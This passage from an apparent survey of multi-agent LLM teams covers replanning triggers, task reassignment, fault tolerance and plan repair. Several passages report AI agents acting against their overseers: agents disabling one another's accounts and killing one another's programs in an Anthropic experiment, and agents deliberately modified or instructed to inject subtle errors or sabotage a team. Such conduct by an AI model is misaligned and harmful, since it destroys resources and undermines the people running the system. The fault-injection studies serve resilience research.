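Perhaps BayesBeliefAgent did well simply because it reconsidered more often than ProAgent. To test this, Goel and colleagues kept the same planner and information about the partner, and changed only what triggered an interruption. One version replanned every ten steps. Another replanned when the partner finished a skill or was holding something relevant to the task. In a third, a separate LLM watched the partner and judged when to replan.

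Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the number of interruptions per episode.

| Kitchen and partners | Contradiction | Every ten steps | Event | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43) | 1,510 (169) | 1,480 (119) |
| Open, cooking | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Open, sourcing | 1,420 (3.0) | 1,395 (51) | 1,370 (115) | 1,400 (98) |
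| Ring, logistics | 663 (1.6) | 695 (67) | 629 (107) | 721 (97) |
| Ring, cooking | 231 (7.5) | 218 (76) | 202 (88) | 201 (111) |
| Ring, sourcing | 506 (9.3) | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) |
| Forced Coordination, logistics | 14 (0.5) | 12 (78) | 16 (8) | 11 (92) |
| Forced Coordination, cooking | 9 (0.3) | 8 (81) | 10 (6) | 7 (96) |
| Forced Coordination, sourcing | 18 (0.6) | 15 (76) | 19 (10) | 14 (89) |

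The contradiction test had the highest reward in only three of the nine rows. It lost by the most with cooking partners in the Open kitchen, where it scored 337 and the ten-step timer scored 515. Most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For instance, the reward of 1,533 has a standard deviation of 410. The contradiction test's advantage is that it achieved roughly the same reward with far fewer interruptions.

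The reduction in LLM calls is smaller than it appears in the table, because the counts leave out the ordinary planning calls that every agent makes when a skill ends. With a limit of 30 steps per skill, an episode of 2,400 steps needs at least 80 such calls. Two interruptions instead of 43 might therefore cut the total by about a third. The LLM judge makes more calls than its count shows, since it needs one each time it considers the partner's behaviour, even when it decides against interrupting.

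Deciding when to interrupt a plan matters more in larger teams, because a replanning request often includes every agent's recent history and so gets longer as the team grows. Liu, You and colleagues measured this growth in a simulated navigation task in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026). A request used 2,847 tokens and took 2.3 seconds with one agent, but used 38,924 tokens and took 29.7 seconds with eight, during which a robot could hit something.

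Replanning can also do harm by making an agent erratic. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, express the choice as a comparison. An agent should make a new plan when

expected gain from the new plan > cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

Paglieri and colleagues had single agents explore a network and play a survival game, and varied how often the agents planned. Intermediate frequencies did better than planning at every step or never planning. The agent that planned at every step also doubled back the most. When the researchers told the model to plan "only when necessary", it tended to plan either always or never. The model was Llama 3.3 70B. A current model might follow the instruction better, but a team would be wise to check before relying on it.

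The next table compares the four triggers. Goel and colleagues didn't count missed changes or needless interruptions, so those columns are based on how each trigger works.

| Trigger | Cost | Changes it can miss | Needless switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Simple to build, but the calls continue when nothing has changed | None for long, but it can be late by up to one interval | Likely if the interval is short |
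| Event | Cheap to detect, but common events cause many calls | Any change that produces no event on the list | Likely if the events are routine |
| LLM judge | An extra call for every check | Changes that the judge overlooks or misreads | Likely if the judge is too cautious |
| Contradiction | Few calls, but someone must define the skills and predict the moves for each | Changes by a partner whose behaviour was uncertain or is not on the list | Rare if the predictions are good |

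An event trigger suits changes that a team can name in advance. The shop's engineers could have the system interrupt every affected worker whenever the database description changes. This would have stopped the page worker halfway through its dollar chart, with almost no overhead. But in the kitchen, partners finish skills all the time, and an agent usually has no reason to change its plan when they do.

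The contradiction test works best when teammates have a few familiar roles and the agent can see what they do, so it suits the kitchen better than most office work. An LLM judge can consider changes that nobody anticipated, so it suits slow, open-ended work, where an extra call takes little time compared with hours spent on an obsolete task. A fixed interval makes sense when changes are frequent or leave no clear sign. It can also back up another trigger by limiting how long an agent continues after that trigger misses a change.

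Whichever trigger a team uses, it needs limits on how often it replans, and those limits should loosen when the plan keeps failing. Liu and colleagues' system, BRACE, normally imposes a waiting period between replanning calls and lets each new plan run for a minimum time. After repeated failures, it can lift these limits. In a difficult robot task, agents that kept their original plan never succeeded, and neither did agents that replanned without limits. BRACE succeeded 80 per cent of the time. It also shortened the replanning requests, so it is unclear how much the limits contributed.

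BayesBeliefAgent has no such exception. In the dishwashing example, a confidence gate of 0.6 blocks the interruption no matter how clear it becomes that both players are washing dishes. A second test after the update could fix this by comparing the agent's own skill with the partner's new one and interrupting if they are the same.

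## Reassigning work and deciding who may change the plan

An agent that stops washing dishes can pick its next activity without asking anyone. Moving a task from one agent to another is harder, because both need to know who now has it. In the online shop, the lead gave the price conversion to the page worker but didn't tell the database worker, and the $20 book ended up priced at 20 cents.

Before a team can reassign work, one agent has to notice that the plan is failing, and an agent, often a different one, needs the authority to change it. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) compared their own system, LATTE, with three common ways of organizing a team.

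MetaGPT, which imitates a small software company, is an example of a fixed pipeline. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect designs the files, a project manager issues a task list, an engineer writes the code and a tester checks it. The tester can run up to five rounds of testing and debugging. But no agent can change the list of files once the engineer has started, so the engineer builds the architect's design even if it turns out to be wrong.

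When a team has a lead, the workers usually run into problems first, and the lead learns of them only if the workers report them. Peers without a lead can respond immediately to problems in their own part of the work, but none of them can take a task away from a colleague, and two of them may start the same repair.

| Structure | Who can see that the plan is failing | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
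| Fixed pipeline | Whoever receives the faulty work | Nobody during the run |
| Lead with workers | Each worker for its own part, and the lead if they report it | The lead |
| Peers without a lead | Each agent for its own part | Each agent for its own work only |
| LATTE | Each worker for its own part, and the lead for the status of every task | Workers may add and claim tasks, but only the lead may take one away |

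### How LATTE moves work between agents

LATTE gives the team a shared task graph. An arrow from one subtask to another means that the second can't start until the first is done. Every subtask has a status (pending, assigned, in progress, done or verified) and either an owner or none. The subtasks that could start right now make up the frontier:

F = {v : v is pending, and every subtask that v depends on is done}

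The orchestrator, an ordinary program, computes the frontier at the start of each round and activates only as many idle workers as there are ready tasks. The agents can change the graph in seven ways.

| Operator | Who may use it | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | Lead or worker | The task is new and the tasks it depends on are already in the graph | Adds a pending task |
| Assign | Lead | The task is pending | Gives it to a worker |
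| Claim | Worker | The task is on the frontier and no other worker owns it | The worker starts it |
| Complete | Worker | The worker owns the task and has started it | Marks it done |
| Release | Lead | The task is assigned or in progress | Removes the owner and makes it pending again |
| Close | Lead | The task is assigned or in progress | Marks it done without waiting for the worker |
| Verify | Lead | The task is done and has no check yet | Adds a task to check it |

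This division of powers follows from what each agent can see. A worker gets a description of its own task and of the tasks directly before it. The lead gets the whole graph and its messages, but not the workers' full transcripts. It can therefore tell when a task is late and what is waiting for it, but not necessarily why the task is late.

If a worker takes no action for four rounds, LATTE's heartbeat check has the orchestrator alert the lead, which decides whether to wait or release the task. Once the task is released, another worker can claim it or the lead can assign it. The lead's instructions also allow it to return the task to the same worker with a clearer explanation.

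### A worker stalls

Suppose the shop's team has a lead, three workers and five tasks:

- A: agree on the format of an order
- B: write the code that reads orders from the database (needs A)
- C: build the page (needs A)
- D: write the tests (needs A)
- E: test the finished page (needs B, C and D)

Worker 1 takes the database code and then goes silent.

| Round | What happens | Frontier afterwards |
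|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1 claims A and completes it | B, C, D |
| 2 | Workers 1, 2 and 3 claim B, C and D | Empty |
| 3–4 | Workers 2 and 3 complete C and D, while worker 1 does nothing | Empty |
| 5–6 | Worker 1 still does nothing, and the others have no work | Empty |
| 7 | The orchestrator alerts the lead, which releases B | B |
| 8 | Workers 2 and 3 both claim B, and the orchestrator accepts worker 2's claim because it comes first | Empty |
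| 9 | Worker 2 completes B | E |
| 10 | Worker 3 claims E and completes it | Empty |

Without the stall, the team would have finished in round 5. Most of the delay comes from the four rounds before the alert. A shorter limit would save time here but would also trigger more alerts about workers that were merely slow.

If worker 1 becomes active again in round 9, it can't mark B as complete, because it no longer owns the task. But the operators control the graph and not the files, so worker 1 could still edit code that worker 2 is now writing. Worker 2 also inherits whatever worker 1 left behind, and may keep any mistakes in it.

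The heartbeat would not have helped with the shop's original problem, because the database worker never went silent. The worker would have marked its code as done, and the lead can't release a completed task. The lead would have to order a check or add a repair task, and it would need some reason to suspect the code first, such as the low scores from neighbouring agents that MeshHeal uses.

LATTE is also better at reassigning tasks than at changing the plan. As Mieczkowski and colleagues define them, its operators can't delete a task or change what an existing task depends on. Suppose the lead learns about the cents while worker 2 is building the page (task C), and wants the price conversion to come first. It can add the conversion as a new task but can't make C wait for it. It could close C and add a new version of the page task that does wait, but closing C marks it as done, so the final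 test might start before the new page exists. The lead can avoid this by adding a new final test too, but only if it notices the problem.

### What the 300 trials showed

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested five team structures on three tasks, with two models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2) and ten repetitions of each combination, for a total of 300 trials. Each team had five agents. The tasks were to find patterns in 400 employee records with uninformative column names, fix eight planted bugs in a signal-processing library, and add six new modules to a text-processing library.

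The fifth structure was a version of LATTE with a frozen graph. Its lead planned and assigned everything at the start, and nobody could change the plan afterwards.

| Structure | Accuracy (%) | Tokens in successful trials | Minutes in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80 | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Peers without a lead | 74 | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Lead with workers | 70 | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Frozen graph | 58 | 297,000 | 6.0 |
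| MetaGPT | 34 | 397,000 | 11.5 |

LATTE's six-point advantage over the peers could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The evidence for its advantage over the team with a lead and workers is a little stronger (p = 0.04). The reduction in token use is much clearer, and a good part of it probably comes from agents interfering less with one another's work. LATTE's agents overwrote a teammate's earlier work about 4 times per trial, compared with 23 times with a lead and workers and 35 times among peers. They were also active in only 49 per cent of rounds, whereas the peers all ran in every round whether or not they had anything to do.

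MetaGPT deserved a better score than it received. Mieczkowski and colleagues used its 2023 code, which puts files where the architect agent chose, and that was not always where the task required them.

Comparing LATTE with the frozen graph is the most useful way to judge whether changing the plan helps. On the library extension, where the instructions named every module, both scored 40 per cent. On debugging, the frozen graph scored 44 per cent and LATTE scored 100. When debugging, a team can't list all the repairs before it has run the tests, and fixing one function may reveal a fault in another. LATTE's leads began with about four tasks on average and let the graph grow, while the leads with a frozen graph had to guess the tasks at the start and listed about eight.

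But freezing the graph removed much more than the ability to reassign work. Workers could no longer claim tasks or add new ones, the lead could not order checks, and the orchestrator stopped adding repair tasks after failed tests. The 22-point gap in overall accuracy reflects all these changes together, and the ability to add newly discovered work may account for most of it.

The evidence on stalled workers has a similar limitation. Mieczkowski and colleagues did not inject any stalls, so any that occurred arose during ordinary work. Leads released at least one task in 36 per cent of LATTE's trials, but without injected stalls we can't tell from that figure how many stalls the leads missed, or how often they took a task from a worker that was about to finish it. The slowest 5 per cent of tasks took at least 130 seconds with LATTE and at least 294 seconds with the frozen graph, as one would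 expect if releasing tasks helps. A version of LATTE without the release operator would have been a better test of that.

### Surviving a fault without changing the plan

Earlier experiments did plant faults, but they measured something else. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put one faulty agent into each of six systems in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, work that began in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. One of their two methods, AutoTransform, rewrites an agent's instructions so that it does its usual job but adds errors that are hard to spot. The other, AutoInject, leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages, by default replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

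The systems had three kinds of structure. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents all talk to one another. In a hierarchy, some agents discuss the problem and another oversees them.

| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The coder | 23.7% |
| Flat team | Camel, SPP | The assistant or programmer | 10.5% |
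| Hierarchy | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater or solver | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to the top agent seeing several answers to the same question. In MAD, two debaters argue and a judge decides, so the judge still has one sound debater when the other is faulty. In the chains, the only coder was the faulty agent. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of having an agent in charge from the benefit of having a second answer. It also tested only two systems of each kind, so it can't rule out that some other feature of MAD and AgentVerse made the difference.

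None of these teams revised its plan. Redundancy can let a team succeed despite a faulty member, but the faulty debater keeps its role, and the judge may never notice the fault. In some settings the added errors even improved the results, by as much as 12.1 per cent when MAD judged pieces of text. So a small fall in performance does not show that a team has noticed a fault, let alone adapted to it.

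Huang and colleagues' two remedies also don't change the plan. The "Challenger" adds to every agent's profile an instruction to question the messages it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads messages and corrects them before they reach other agents. Together they recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems, Self-collaboration and Camel. But the faulty agent keeps producing errors, and the other agents have to catch each one.

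Outvoting a failing agent may be the best choice for a short task, or when no other agent can do its job. On a long task it gets expensive, as it did for Symphony-Coord, which uses this approach, whereas MeshHeal isolates failing agents. Extra answers also don't fix a plan that has become wrong for every agent. For example, two debaters with the same outdated description of the shop's database would both list the book at $2,000.

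### Why the best member doesn't get more say

A team can also adapt by changing how much influence each member has, instead of reassigning tasks. If one member clearly knows most about the problem, the others should give its opinion more weight. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teammates mostly don't do this.

Their teams had four agents, which discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. Some tasks came from research on human teams, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one agent received the expert explanations. Others were hard exam-style questions, where different models are good at different things. Pappu and colleagues measured how far a team fell short of its best member:

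shortfall = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

On the exam questions, the shortfall was between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent.

One possible reason is that the team can't tell who the expert is. To test this, Pappu and colleagues told some teams which member was the expert. These teams still did worse than the expert working alone, and this gap was larger than the gap between informed and uninformed teams. The teams therefore lost more by not using an expert they knew about than by not recognizing the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. Human teams, by contrast, generally match their expert once they know who it is.

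The voting rule makes deference harder than necessary, because the expert has only one of four votes and wins only if others abandon their own answers. On the exam questions, the teams also knew only which member had the most expertise on the problem, not whether its answer was right, so some hesitation was reasonable. But the agents compromised even though Pappu and colleagues had tuned the prompts to encourage deference.

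Compromise can also protect a team from a bad member. When Pappu and colleagues instructed one agent to sabotage the team, performance hardly fell, because the others diluted its influence just as they would dilute an expert's. In a task graph, by contrast, each task has a single owner, so a worker's answer reaches the next task undiluted whether the worker is good or bad.

The experiments with tasks from research on human teams used small models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Newer models might do better, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a partial improvement on a related test. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual members held favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly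 about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. So in most of these groups, an agent that alone knows why a plan is wrong can't count on getting the group to change it.

### When a leader helps

If discussion works so badly, a team could appoint a leader instead. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in several settings, with mixed results. Unlike the shop's team, its agents each serve a different user and have no shared goal, but they still have to revise their plans around one another.

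In one setting, four to sixteen researchers each have an agent running jobs on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents reached 30 per cent, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers reached 64 per cent. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

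Here, a leader helped at every team size, even when it could only give advice. Without one, no agent took responsibility for deciding whose job should wait. When leaders were told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not.

In another setting, four agents try to merge code changes before a deadline that not all of them can meet. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value. With a leader, a list of priorities and an early decision to drop the least valuable change, they achieved 97 per cent. Opus 5 agents that had the list but no leader did about as well, so the improvement came from the list.

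Adding a leader made almost no difference when agents ordered food or booked trips for a group. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which the team had ignored one user's request, such as wanting only a side dish. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 47 per cent of reruns when only a leader could check out, and in 46 per cent when nothing was changed. Without the unchanged reruns, the leader would have seemed to help, because every original run had failed. The problem was that agents checked out before reading their messages. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read them all, the figure rose to 73 per cent.

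Adding a leader therefore seems worthwhile when no agent is making a necessary decision. If the agents lack information, or have received it but not read it, making sure they see it is simpler than adding a leader.

Paliskara and colleagues also recorded what happens when an agent stops and nobody can take over its work. In a simulated clinic, each patient who phones has their own agent, which the software permanently retires after five empty replies in a row. GPT-5.6 Terra agents were often retired in a version where agents couldn't message one another. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, 75 calls went to retired agents and got no answer. These included follow-up calls from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time. A rule like LATTE's release, which returns a silent agent's task to the queue, might have helped some of these patients.

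When agents have no agreed authority, the result can be worse than a missed appointment. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents took one another's interference for sabotage and began disabling each other's accounts and killing each other's programs. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. These agents had incompatible instructions, which a well-run team shouldn't have. But a team could still have a milder conflict if its lead changed the plan and only some workers heard about it.

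### Teams of dozens, and of a thousand

Appointing a leader did little to help larger groups of agents that Anthropic asked to build a computer game. Each group had 10 to 80 agents, a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours to work. Some groups were only told to form teams, some were told which kinds of team to form, such as programmers and play testers, and some had a "CEO" that assigned the work. The games were bad under all three arrangements.

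The choice of model mattered far more than the team structure. Eighty Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game. Proposals often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them instead of reworking them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. That avoids conflicts, but an agent that has to take over a teammate's part will have little experience with it. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work.

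Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. When a released task appears on a graph, several idle agents may well try to claim it at once, so LATTE's simple rule that the first claim wins is more important than it seems.

The best evidence that a large team can keep its plan up to date is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their first attempts had failed because, as Anthropic describes it, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) adds that they duplicated work. The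 project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph of statements to prove. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and others could look up which pieces were ready.

The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows that the agents revised this plan while they worked. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned route to a result after a colleague pointed out an error in it. On the fourth, an agent checked a colleague's estimate that a certain step would take days and found that the step, as stated, relied on a theorem expected to take months. On the fifth morning, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major component. The agents cut that estimate in the afternoon and finished the component that evening. By the seventh day, the project's graph of dependencies had changed enough that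 the count of relevant theorems dropped, although no work was lost. LATTE's operators don't provide for this kind of change to the dependencies.

Claude chose most of the published excerpts itself. They show that agents can correct one another's plans in a long project, but they don't show how often a bad plan went unnoticed. People also occasionally intervened to say which parts had priority.

A later experiment removed both Prove2Me and the human guidance. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. The lead was told to divide and assign the work, and the helpers were told to ask the lead when a task was unclear. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in an ordinary database. The team had a head start, with a list of 60 statements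 to prove and 47 smaller results from the first proof.

When teams of 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. A lead can't solve this by reassigning work, since every worker stalls at once. The thousand agents each got a separate machine.

Lean also prevents agents from passing off faulty proofs as finished, because its checker rejects them. Most other teams have no such safeguard against faulty work. The statement to be proved may still be false, or may not be what the next step needs. In the August run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones.

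## Responding when tools, messages or resources change

Some disruptions come from outside the team, as when the Fermat agents' shared machine ran out of memory. Tools also stop working, messages go missing and roads close. When a tool is missing, a single agent only has to change its own plan, but a team must also tell every member whose work relied on that tool. Most experiments on outside changes test one agent at a time, so they leave out this need to tell teammates.

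### Tools that fail

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave single agents 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and interfered with one tool call in each. The call timed out, the tool disappeared, a parameter was renamed, or the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 per cent. Only the wrong value came without an error message. Six models ran 1,920 trials, some of them with no fault.

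| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem (%) | Same final state as a fault-free run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 63.3 |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 39.9 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 |
| Wrong value | 58.8 | 60.4 |

Agents rarely overlooked an error message but missed about two in five wrong values. The shop's database worker faces the harder case, a wrong value, because 2000 looks like a valid number.

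In the last column, Kraishan counts an agent as recovered if its files, bookings and so on end up exactly as they did when the same model did the task without a fault. Even two fault-free runs of the same model matched only 63.3 per cent of the time, so a rate of about 60 per cent after a timeout is within normal variation. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

Kraishan's explanation is that no retry can bring back a lost tool, so the agent has to find another way to do the task. But Kraishan also writes that each fault happens once and later calls work normally. If this is also true of the missing tool, some agents may have failed because they believed the notice and never tried the tool again.

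The figure for wrong values can overstate how well agents recover. An agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user can still count as recovered, because it has changed nothing in its surroundings. In a team, the agent would give that false report to a colleague.

Asking two of the models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected made no difference. They noticed 60.6 per cent of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6 per cent with it. Kraishan suggests that a general reminder loses its effect while an agent is carrying out a plan. Both models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so other models might respond differently.

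A more detailed warning did help in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), another test of single agents. Its 400 tasks include four kinds of fault, in which the tool either gives an error message or silently returns a wrong result, and the fault either affects one call or lasts. The table gives the average recovery rate of nine models warned about tool failures. An agent recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when the task had become impossible.

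| | Affects one call | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Silent wrong result | 28% | 18% |

The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 7 to 43 per cent on tasks with a temporary silent fault. Unlike Kraishan's instruction, it described how tools might fail and what to do about it. Some of the wrong results may also have been easier to spot, since Zhu and colleagues give a negative stock count as an example. But they used the warning only in runs that contained a fault, so they didn't measure whether it caused false alarms like those in the kitchen experiment.

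### Changes of time and place

A timeout often needs only a second try, but a change in the agent's surroundings can invalidate decisions it has already carried out. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 tasks for single agents. In one, an agent sends a van to deliver insulin to a clinic, and an emergency order then shortens the clinic's opening hours. The agent has to cancel the delivery and find a faster van.

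The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35 per cent of the tasks. It completed 42 per cent of the easy ones, which need at most one correction, and 24 per cent of the hard ones, where one problem causes others. The change had made 30 tasks impossible, and the model correctly reported this 52 per cent of the time. These models came out before GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so current models may do better.

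When Hui and colleagues removed the mid-task changes, all four models they compared scored higher, and the models' ranking changed. A model's score when conditions stay fixed is therefore a poor guide to how well it adapts.

The models handled expired deadlines and moved items fairly well. They did much worse when priorities changed order, a route closed, a failure at one site spread to others, or a handover between sites failed. Teams also risk failed handovers, though here one agent controlled everything.

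In failed runs, agents often kept trying the old plan. Others noticed the problem but misread it, for instance by treating a legal restriction as a technical error. Still others made a sensible correction but didn't check that it was enough. One agent, for example, reallocated supplies without confirming that they covered the full demand.

Hui and colleagues also trained a small model on examples with such mistakes removed. Its score rose from 11 to 27 per cent. More than two fifths of that gain came from the impossible tasks, so a large part of what the model learned was when to give up.

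In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in agents that work through a computer's command line. They started with tasks an agent could already do, then changed something its solution relied on while keeping the task solvable. The agents often came across evidence of the change but didn't work out what it meant. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) also reports that agents adapt poorly when the hidden rules of their environment change.

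### Messages that go missing or arrive changed

There is much better evidence about teams when the fault is in a message. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupted 15,882 messages in teams working on 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair. They compared three structures:

- In a chain, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
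- In the "flat" team, the worker also sends its evidence straight to the deciding agent.
- In a hierarchy, a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.

After a fault, the flat team succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for each of the others. Almost all of this advantage came from cases where the final message delivering the evidence was lost, in which the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'. When the fault affected the request to the worker or the information the worker got back, the difference was under one percentage point, because both copies of the evidence then depended on the same bad input.

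The experiment favours the flat team because Zhou and colleagues left the direct message untouched and disrupted the other one. A real network problem could disrupt both.

A team can also recover from a lost message if it gets another chance to fetch the information. In one set of website administration tasks, a result was lost on its way back to the worker in 110 runs. The worker later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

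Incomplete messages are harder to handle than missing ones. Among failures with full records, 76 per cent of those caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with none of those caused by lost evidence. A deciding agent can detect that a message is missing, but it may accept a tidy report that lacks three fields. In one such case the team's answer was right, but the run counted as a failure because the required evidence was missing. The failure rates therefore overstate how often the teams gave wrong answers.

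Changing the model rescued at most 4.5 per cent of failed runs, while changing to the flat structure rescued between 19 and 27 per cent. The flat team had a spare source of information, like the debating teams in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but it didn't revise its plan.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two protections. Resending messages and ignoring duplicates fixed lost and repeated messages. Checking the evidence, and fetching it again if something was missing or inconsistent, fixed incomplete and altered ones. With both protections, the chain succeeded in all 18 runs where the fault affected only the first delivery, and in none of the 18 where it also affected the replacement. Fault-free runs need no extra requests if the evidence is fetched again only when a check fails.

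### Repairing the plan or starting again

Once a team knows that its surroundings have changed, it has to decide how much of the plan to replace. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) sets out the choice in terms of costs. Let V be the value of the best plan still available, and let d be the damage to the old plan, from 0 for none to 1 for total destruction. Replanning costs c_P and achieves V. Repair costs c_R(d), and its result falls short of the best plan by Δ(d). Leaving aside the cost of disturbing other arrangements, repair is better when

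c_R(d) + Δ(d) < c_P

Both terms on the left grow with the damage. At d = 1 their sum is at least c_P, because repairing a ruined plan amounts to replanning with extra restrictions. Repair is therefore better until the damage reaches some level, after which replanning is better. A team should usually tolerate more damage before it replans, because a new plan may require several agents to change what they are doing.

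Suppose the shop's team has finished eight steps when the database switches to cents:

| Step | Uses the results of |
|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the format of an order | – |
| 2. Write the database query | 1 |
| 3. Lay out the page | 1 |
| 4. Build the price column | 2, 3 |
| 5. Build the spending chart | 2, 3 |
| 6. Build the date filter | 2, 3 |
| 7. Test the prices | 4, 5 |
| 8. Test the dates | 6 |

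The team could respond in several ways:

| Response | Steps redone | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to dollars in the query | 2, 7 | 2 |
| Leave the query alone and convert wherever prices appear | 4, 5, 7 | 3 |
| Redo the query and everything that depends on it | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |
| Start again | 1 to 8 | 8 |

The difference between two steps and six comes from how much the team knows about its own plan. If the task graph records only that the date filter depends on the query, the team has no reason to leave the filter alone. The team also needs to know that the filter uses dates and not prices.

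A repair that is too narrow can fail altogether. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) describes a system that replans only the subtask in progress and leaves finished ones alone. This avoids needless work, but here it would rule out the repair that takes the least effort, because the query is already a finished subtask.

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to revise a holiday itinerary after a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. None of them involves a team of agents. In full replanning, an LLM extracts the traveller's requirements and a conventional solver builds a new itinerary. Hierarchical repair, which uses no LLM, replaces the part of the plan that failed, then a larger part if that doesn't work. In local editing, an LLM adds, replaces or deletes individual items.

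The table shows results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the LLM. The first number in each pair is for 500 cases with one disruption, and the second is for 200 cases with two or three at once. The figures for edits and kept items cover only successful repairs.

| Method | Success (%) | Edits | Original items kept (%) | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0 / 93.0 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 65 / 57 | 1,369 / 1,594 |
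| Hierarchical repair | 96.8 / 89.0 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 93 / 87 | 0 / 0 |
| Local editing | 87.8 / 67.0 | 1.0 / 2.1 | 93 / 86 | 23,469 / 67,631 |

After a single disruption, hierarchical repair was as successful as full replanning and kept far more of the trip. With several disruptions it did slightly worse, and it hit its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 cases. Local editing made few changes but used the most tokens by far.

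The comparison is a little unfair to full replanning, because Yuan and colleagues didn't instruct the solver to keep existing bookings where possible. If they had, it would probably have changed fewer of them.

Targeted repair also works badly when the faults are spread through the plan. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), an LLM tried to correct 51 faulty plans written by GPT-3.5. Targeted repair fixed almost none of them, and revising the whole plan worked better. Targeted repair required the LLM to locate the fault and then fix it, and it could fail at either step.

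### Repairing a team's work

*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies plan repair to teams of agents. The system records what each subtask must produce, the conditions the result must meet, and which later subtasks use it. It checks results during the run and chooses between a smaller and a larger repair. If an agent already has the inputs it needs, the system corrects or repeats only that agent's action. If something is missing, it adds subtasks or revises unfinished ones.

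In one example, three agents plan a family trip with a budget of $3,000. One picks the cities, another researches hotels and transport, and the third assembles the itinerary. When the research comes back cut off, Dittany repeats it with the same list of cities. Later, the chosen hotels cost $2,880 and the transport $720, which puts the trip $600 over budget. None of the other hotels is both cheap enough and suitable for the family, so Dittany orders more hotel research, picks hotels costing $1,980 and assembles a $2,700 trip. This repair takes three steps, as many as the original plan, but it keeps the route and the transport.

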